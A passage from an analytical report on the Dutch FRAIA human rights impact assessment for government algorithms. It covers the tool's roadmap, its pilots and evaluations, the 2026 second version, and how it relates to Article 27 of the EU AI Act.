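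The team now repeats the roadmap for the version without the language variable. Non-native speakers still make up 25% of those selected, possibly because other variables, such as neighbourhood, partly stand in for language. The team therefore still has to check for discrimination after removing a variable. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights takes a similar approach in *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), its test for risk profiling. The Institute first asks whether a profile distinguishes directly or indirectly by race or nationality, and then whether the aim is legitimate and the profiling suitable, necessary and proportionate.

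Finally, the city weighs finding 25 more errors than it would with random selection against checking about 25 more non-native speakers. Approval seems defensible if the errors are substantial and the city adds regular audits, a yearly count by language group and an end date. If most of the errors are trivial, the city should keep selecting at random. A team can follow every step and still reject its algorithm, as in the text's own fraud example, where the algorithm fails on discrimination because the stigma outweighs the benefits even after mitigation.

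### The risk that a team persuades itself

A team that badly wanted the algorithm could have reached a different result from the same figures. It might have chosen yellow, compared 60 errors only with 25, and dismissed the milder version as less effective. No outsider has to approve the result, and Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated ten completed assessments for the ministry, observe that completing FRAIA can feel arbitrary because the organisation itself decides when an answer is sufficient and whether a right has been violated.

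Gerards accepts much of this. She told Morozovaite that the procedure does not guarantee "a substantively good outcome", but that it is the best way she knows to reach one that most people can accept. The team can make the final choice or leave it to politicians. Either way, she advises the team to record carefully why it believes the benefits outweigh the harm, so that it has "a convincing story to tell" if the decision comes before a higher authority.

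Acceptance by most people is a weak standard for rights that exist partly to protect minorities, such as the non-native speakers in the example. The written record is a better answer to the objection, because a judge or council member who reads it can ask why the team chose yellow, or what the language variable added. But the 2021 text does not oblige a public body to publish the record, so they may not get to see it.

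## Use, evaluation and the second version, 2021 to 2026

### The dispute over obligation

In *Xenophobic Machines*, its October 2021 report on the childcare benefits scandal, Amnesty International repeated the demand it first made in 2019 for a binding human rights test. The ministry had by then commissioned a test, but public bodies were free to ignore it.

Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 took up the demand in a 2022 motion, which parliament adopted. They asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before a public body used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

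Parliament adopted another motion in 2023, on high-risk algorithms in central government. According to Blijden and colleagues, MPs wanted the government to assess all of these with FRAIA and enter them in the Algorithm Register, the public list of government algorithms. Straatman and colleagues describe the same motion as a request to publish the FRAIA results in the register. The same year, the state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, also promised the Senate that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI.

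The cabinet did not go as far as the motions. According to Straatman and colleagues' summary of its replies, the government must put all new high-risk AI and algorithms, but not existing systems, through a human rights assessment without waiting for the EU AI Act. The cabinet did not prescribe FRAIA in particular. It called repeating the assessment desirable, said that public bodies could publish the results, and planned to include a human rights assessment in the Algorithm Framework, an overview of standards and suggested tools.

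There is still no general Dutch law that obliges a public body to complete a FRAIA. The motion was a request to the government and the cabinet's reply was a statement of policy, so neither created a legal duty. In February 2026, Blijden and colleagues named only one legal obligation, the forthcoming one in Article 27 of the AI Act. Most of the organisations they interviewed had no clear criterion for starting a FRAIA and decided case by case.

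Gerards doubts that FRAIA should be compulsory. She told Morozovaite that it may work because the people who use it are motivated, and that a compulsory version could become a "paper tiger". Straatman and colleagues had a similar worry about officials who treat it as a box to tick. This is a serious argument, because FRAIA depends on honest discussion. But a voluntary tool is likely to miss the organisations that care least about rights, and even interested ones were hard to find. When the ministry offered municipalities guided pilots in 2023, too few applied, and it still struggled to fill the places after opening them to other bodies.

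### Fifteen guided pilots

The ministry had asked Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists within central government, to guide the pilots. The pilots were meant to encourage the use of FRAIA and to collect feedback on it. Of the 15 cases in Straatman and colleagues, eight came from seven municipalities. The others included algorithms at the tax authority, the military police and the Education Inspectorate. The 15 systems included both rule-based and machine-learning algorithms, some still planned and some already in use. One case, on generative AI, was unfinished when the evaluation appeared in June 2024.

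The moderators planned five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days, with three to twenty people in a session. Participants who had been sceptical were "always positively surprised afterwards". They liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices, and said they now better understood why rights and ethics needed discussing. They also found the process long and some questions unclear or irrelevant, and had trouble finding a time that suited everyone. External developers found the sessions instructive, but several pointed out that they would have to bill the client for the hours.

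Before starting the assessment, some organisations could not tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or affected a fundamental right, and they did not want to spend hours finding out. They all wanted a quick preliminary scan. One suggested completing Part 4 first, so that a team could stop if it found no effect on rights. The evaluators objected that the parts depend on each other. In some pilots, the team found no interference with a right but did find ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible. A team that had stopped early could have missed those problems.

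The two groups of moderators disagreed about whether five hours was enough. The Rijks ICT Gilde found that participants often had time to discuss matters such as data quality only in the abstract. The Utrecht moderators thought that further investigation was the organisation's job, and that the sessions could prompt it.

The favourable verdict should be treated with some caution because Data School staff helped to run the pilots and to evaluate them. Muis had co-written FRAIA, and Julia Straatman later helped write the second version. The participants were volunteers, and a moderator was there to explain the questions. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that a guided session can be worthwhile, but it is a weak guide to what a team does without a moderator. The complaints are more convincing because the evaluators had little reason to exaggerate them.

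### Ten completed assessments

The ministry commissioned the second evaluation from Hooghiemstra & Partners, the consultancy that had recommended an impact assessment for government algorithms in 2019. Blijden and colleagues studied the documents teams had written. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five supplied ten completed FRAIAs, on systems from simple decision trees to generative AI, and six privacy assessments, some of them DPIAs. The evaluators also interviewed the organisations, except for one that answered in writing.

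They sorted all 570 answers into four categories. An answer was complete if it dealt with every element of the question and gave reasons, and sufficient if it covered the main elements without clear support. It was incomplete if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. The fourth category was for answers they could not grade, mostly because the PDF form had cut off the text.

| Part of FRAIA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not graded |
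|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use of the results | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights roadmap | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

About 30% of all answers were therefore incomplete. Four of the ten assessments were of high quality, but the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often consisting of only a few keywords.

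Some gaps weakened the later parts of the assessments. In three assessments the evaluators could not tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, which makes it hard to judge later whether the algorithm is necessary. In four, the team cited no legal provision or did not explain why a general one allowed the algorithm. Teams also understood "bias" in different ways. Some wrote about data quality, apparently assuming that good data could not be biased, while others listed the indicators they used. Several teams answered only "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm.

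In the roadmap, teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some argued that an algorithm was effective because it improved on the old way of working, without showing that it would achieve its aim. The better assessments named the rights and the relevant laws, took the perspective of the people affected, and considered options without technology.

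When asked about effects on citizens, many teams described effects on their own organisation. Interviewees said group discussion worked fairly well for the earlier parts but less well for the roadmap, because participants soon argued from their own position and sometimes turned to the rights the algorithm might benefit. This is a problem for Gerards's idea that agreement within a team makes the judgement less subjective, because team members who all work for the organisation may agree too easily.

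Lack of expertise probably explains much of the difference in quality. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Four of the five had a facilitator, but the facilitators mainly kept the sessions on track, and the evaluators could not always link their guidance to better answers.

The evaluation covered only ten documents from five organisations that volunteered, so it cannot represent all Dutch public bodies. Organisations that trusted their own work may have been more willing to share it, in which case the typical FRAIA is worse than these. The evaluators also gave credit, especially in Part 2, for information that appeared only in the accompanying privacy assessment. They checked whether an answer fitted the question and the rest of the document but could not check it against the algorithm, so a well-argued FRAIA could still be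 factually wrong.

Blijden and colleagues add that a good conversation can still produce a poor document. All the organisations said FRAIA had started an ethical discussion that they had rarely or never had before. That may well be true, but the only evidence is their own account. The interviewers also planned to ask whether a FRAIA had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm. The published findings do not include an answer, although such a case would be the best evidence that FRAIA affects decisions.

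The privacy assessments are relevant to the dispute over whether FRAIA should be compulsory. The evaluators rated all six as reasonable to excellent, including some that accompanied a hastily completed FRAIA. Unlike FRAIA, a DPIA can be compulsory, but this does not seem to have reduced it to a formality in these organisations. Officials also know privacy law better and can consult guidance from regulators, which hardly exists for the roadmap. Still, the comparison suggests that people can do a compulsory assessment carefully when they have the necessary knowledge. The six weak FRAIAs came from organisations that had volunteered for the evaluation.

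### The second version

The second version appeared in mid-February 2026, after Blijden and colleagues had finished their draft, so their findings cover only the first version. Gerards, Muis and Vankan wrote the new version with Straatman and Max Boiten. Schäfer is credited only for the 2021 version. Gerards and colleagues say they streamlined the tool in response to users' feedback, and that nobody has to redo an assessment completed with the first version.

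The second version's questionnaire has 68 numbered questions and a closing part, up from 57 questions in the first, but it looks lighter because the long explanations and the list of fundamental rights are now in a separate guide. Part 3 grew from 19 questions to 25 and Part 4 from 7 to 16. Part 2, which users had found repetitive, shrank from 23 to 18, and most teams can skip three or four of those because the form now separates rules written by people from models that learn from data. Even on the shortest route, a team answers about 55 questions.

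Part 4 is longer, but a team may not need all of it. The team first lists the rights at stake and narrows the list to those the algorithm will realistically affect. A lawyer then checks the AI Act, data protection law, equal treatment law and other legislation, and looks for court rulings with concrete criteria. The team goes on to the nine questions about seriousness, suitability and necessity only if the legislation and rulings do not settle the matter. To judge seriousness, the team now estimates how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it, and combines the two into a serious, medium or light interference. This rating replaces the earlier three colours. If the use of the algorithm is unreasonable at the suitability or necessity step, the team has to stop and rethink its plan.

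The final weighing of interests has moved to the new Part 5, where the team sets out which interests the algorithm serves and harms, and writes advice on whether to use it and on what conditions. A responsible official or politician then decides and must explicitly accept or reject the remaining risks. This addresses one complaint well, since some interviewees had not known whom they were writing for or how the outcome should be used in a decision.

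It is less clear whether the second version will end teams' habit of writing from the organisation's viewpoint. Part 3 now asks which groups the algorithm may affect, what harm it may do them, whether they have a say and whether they can opt out. These questions are an improvement, but the second version also tells teams to include the organisation's own interests, such as costs, in the final balance. A team already inclined to think of its own workload may give it too much weight. Involving citizens also remains a suggestion.

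*Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the new guide that accompanies the questionnaire, uses examples to address the complaint about bias. For instance, if an organisation estimates the risk of incapacity for work from career interruptions, women will score higher because they take longer leave when they have children. The guide also replaces the list of 16 roles, which had confused participants in the pilots, with a list of nine. The questionnaire recommends a group of four to seven people in the same room. Its suggested sessions total five hours, as in the pilots, not counting the lawyer's research.

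The second version includes new advice on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. A public body usually buys such a model ready-made, so it does not know exactly what data the supplier used or how the model arrives at an answer. Gerards and colleagues advise teams to ask the supplier for documentation and, if possible, to invite the supplier to the discussion. They also advise teams to assume that the model is biased and to look for the bias in its output. For example, an image generator may usually depict nurses as women and builders as men. A chatbot can serve many purposes, which makes it hard to say whether it achieves its aim, so teams are asked to assess specific uses and to consider how to prevent others. This advice is sensible, but it cannot make up for information that the supplier withholds.

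Several requests remain unmet. Both evaluations recommended a preliminary scan, but the second version only describes the algorithms it is meant for, which are those that have direct legal effects or influence how the government categorises people. FRAIA and the DPIA are still separate documents, and the team still judges for itself whether an answer is sufficient.

### Article 27 and FRAIA's influence on it

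Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems. Blijden and colleagues list six required elements:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
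- human oversight
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including a complaints procedure

The second version of FRAIA has questions on each of these, and an icon marks the ones that correspond to Article 27.

Gerards told Morozovaite that the Article 27 assessment was based on her team's work, which had reached the European Parliament through Kim Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP. The legislative history makes this route plausible. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no such assessment, and Parliament added one in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023. Sparrentak was one of the Greens' negotiators on the act. She belonged to GroenLinks, whose MPs in The Hague had pressed for a binding test, so she probably knew FRAIA.

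Parliament's draft was also closer to FRAIA than the final article is. The draft would have required users of a system to state its purpose, where and when they would use it, and whether it complied with fundamental rights law. If they could not find a plan to reduce the harm, they could not have used the system. Gerards gave the interview before the final text came out, so she may have had a draft in mind.

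Even so, it is an overstatement to say the final article was "based on" FRAIA. In December 2020, at least six months before FRAIA came out, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights urged the EU to consider mandatory impact assessments covering all fundamental rights. Amnesty had asked the Dutch government for something similar a year earlier. The article also lacks the most distinctive part of FRAIA, because none of the article's six elements requires an organisation to show that an interference is suitable, necessary and proportionate. FRAIA was most likely one of several influences and a practical demonstration that such an assessment could be done.

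Blijden and colleagues expected Article 27 to apply from August 2026, which was correct when they wrote. In July 2026 the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027, the date set for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

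The European Union also changed Article 27. Where an organisation's DPIA already meets a requirement, the organisation may now refer to it or copy parts of it, which should reduce some of the double work that Gerards had called a burden. The EU's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify compliance. If the template covers only the six elements listed in Article 27, a public body could meet its legal duty with much less work than FRAIA requires, and without justifying the interference with fundamental rights. FRAIA would then remain voluntary for bodies that choose the template and for those whose algorithms fall outside Article 27.
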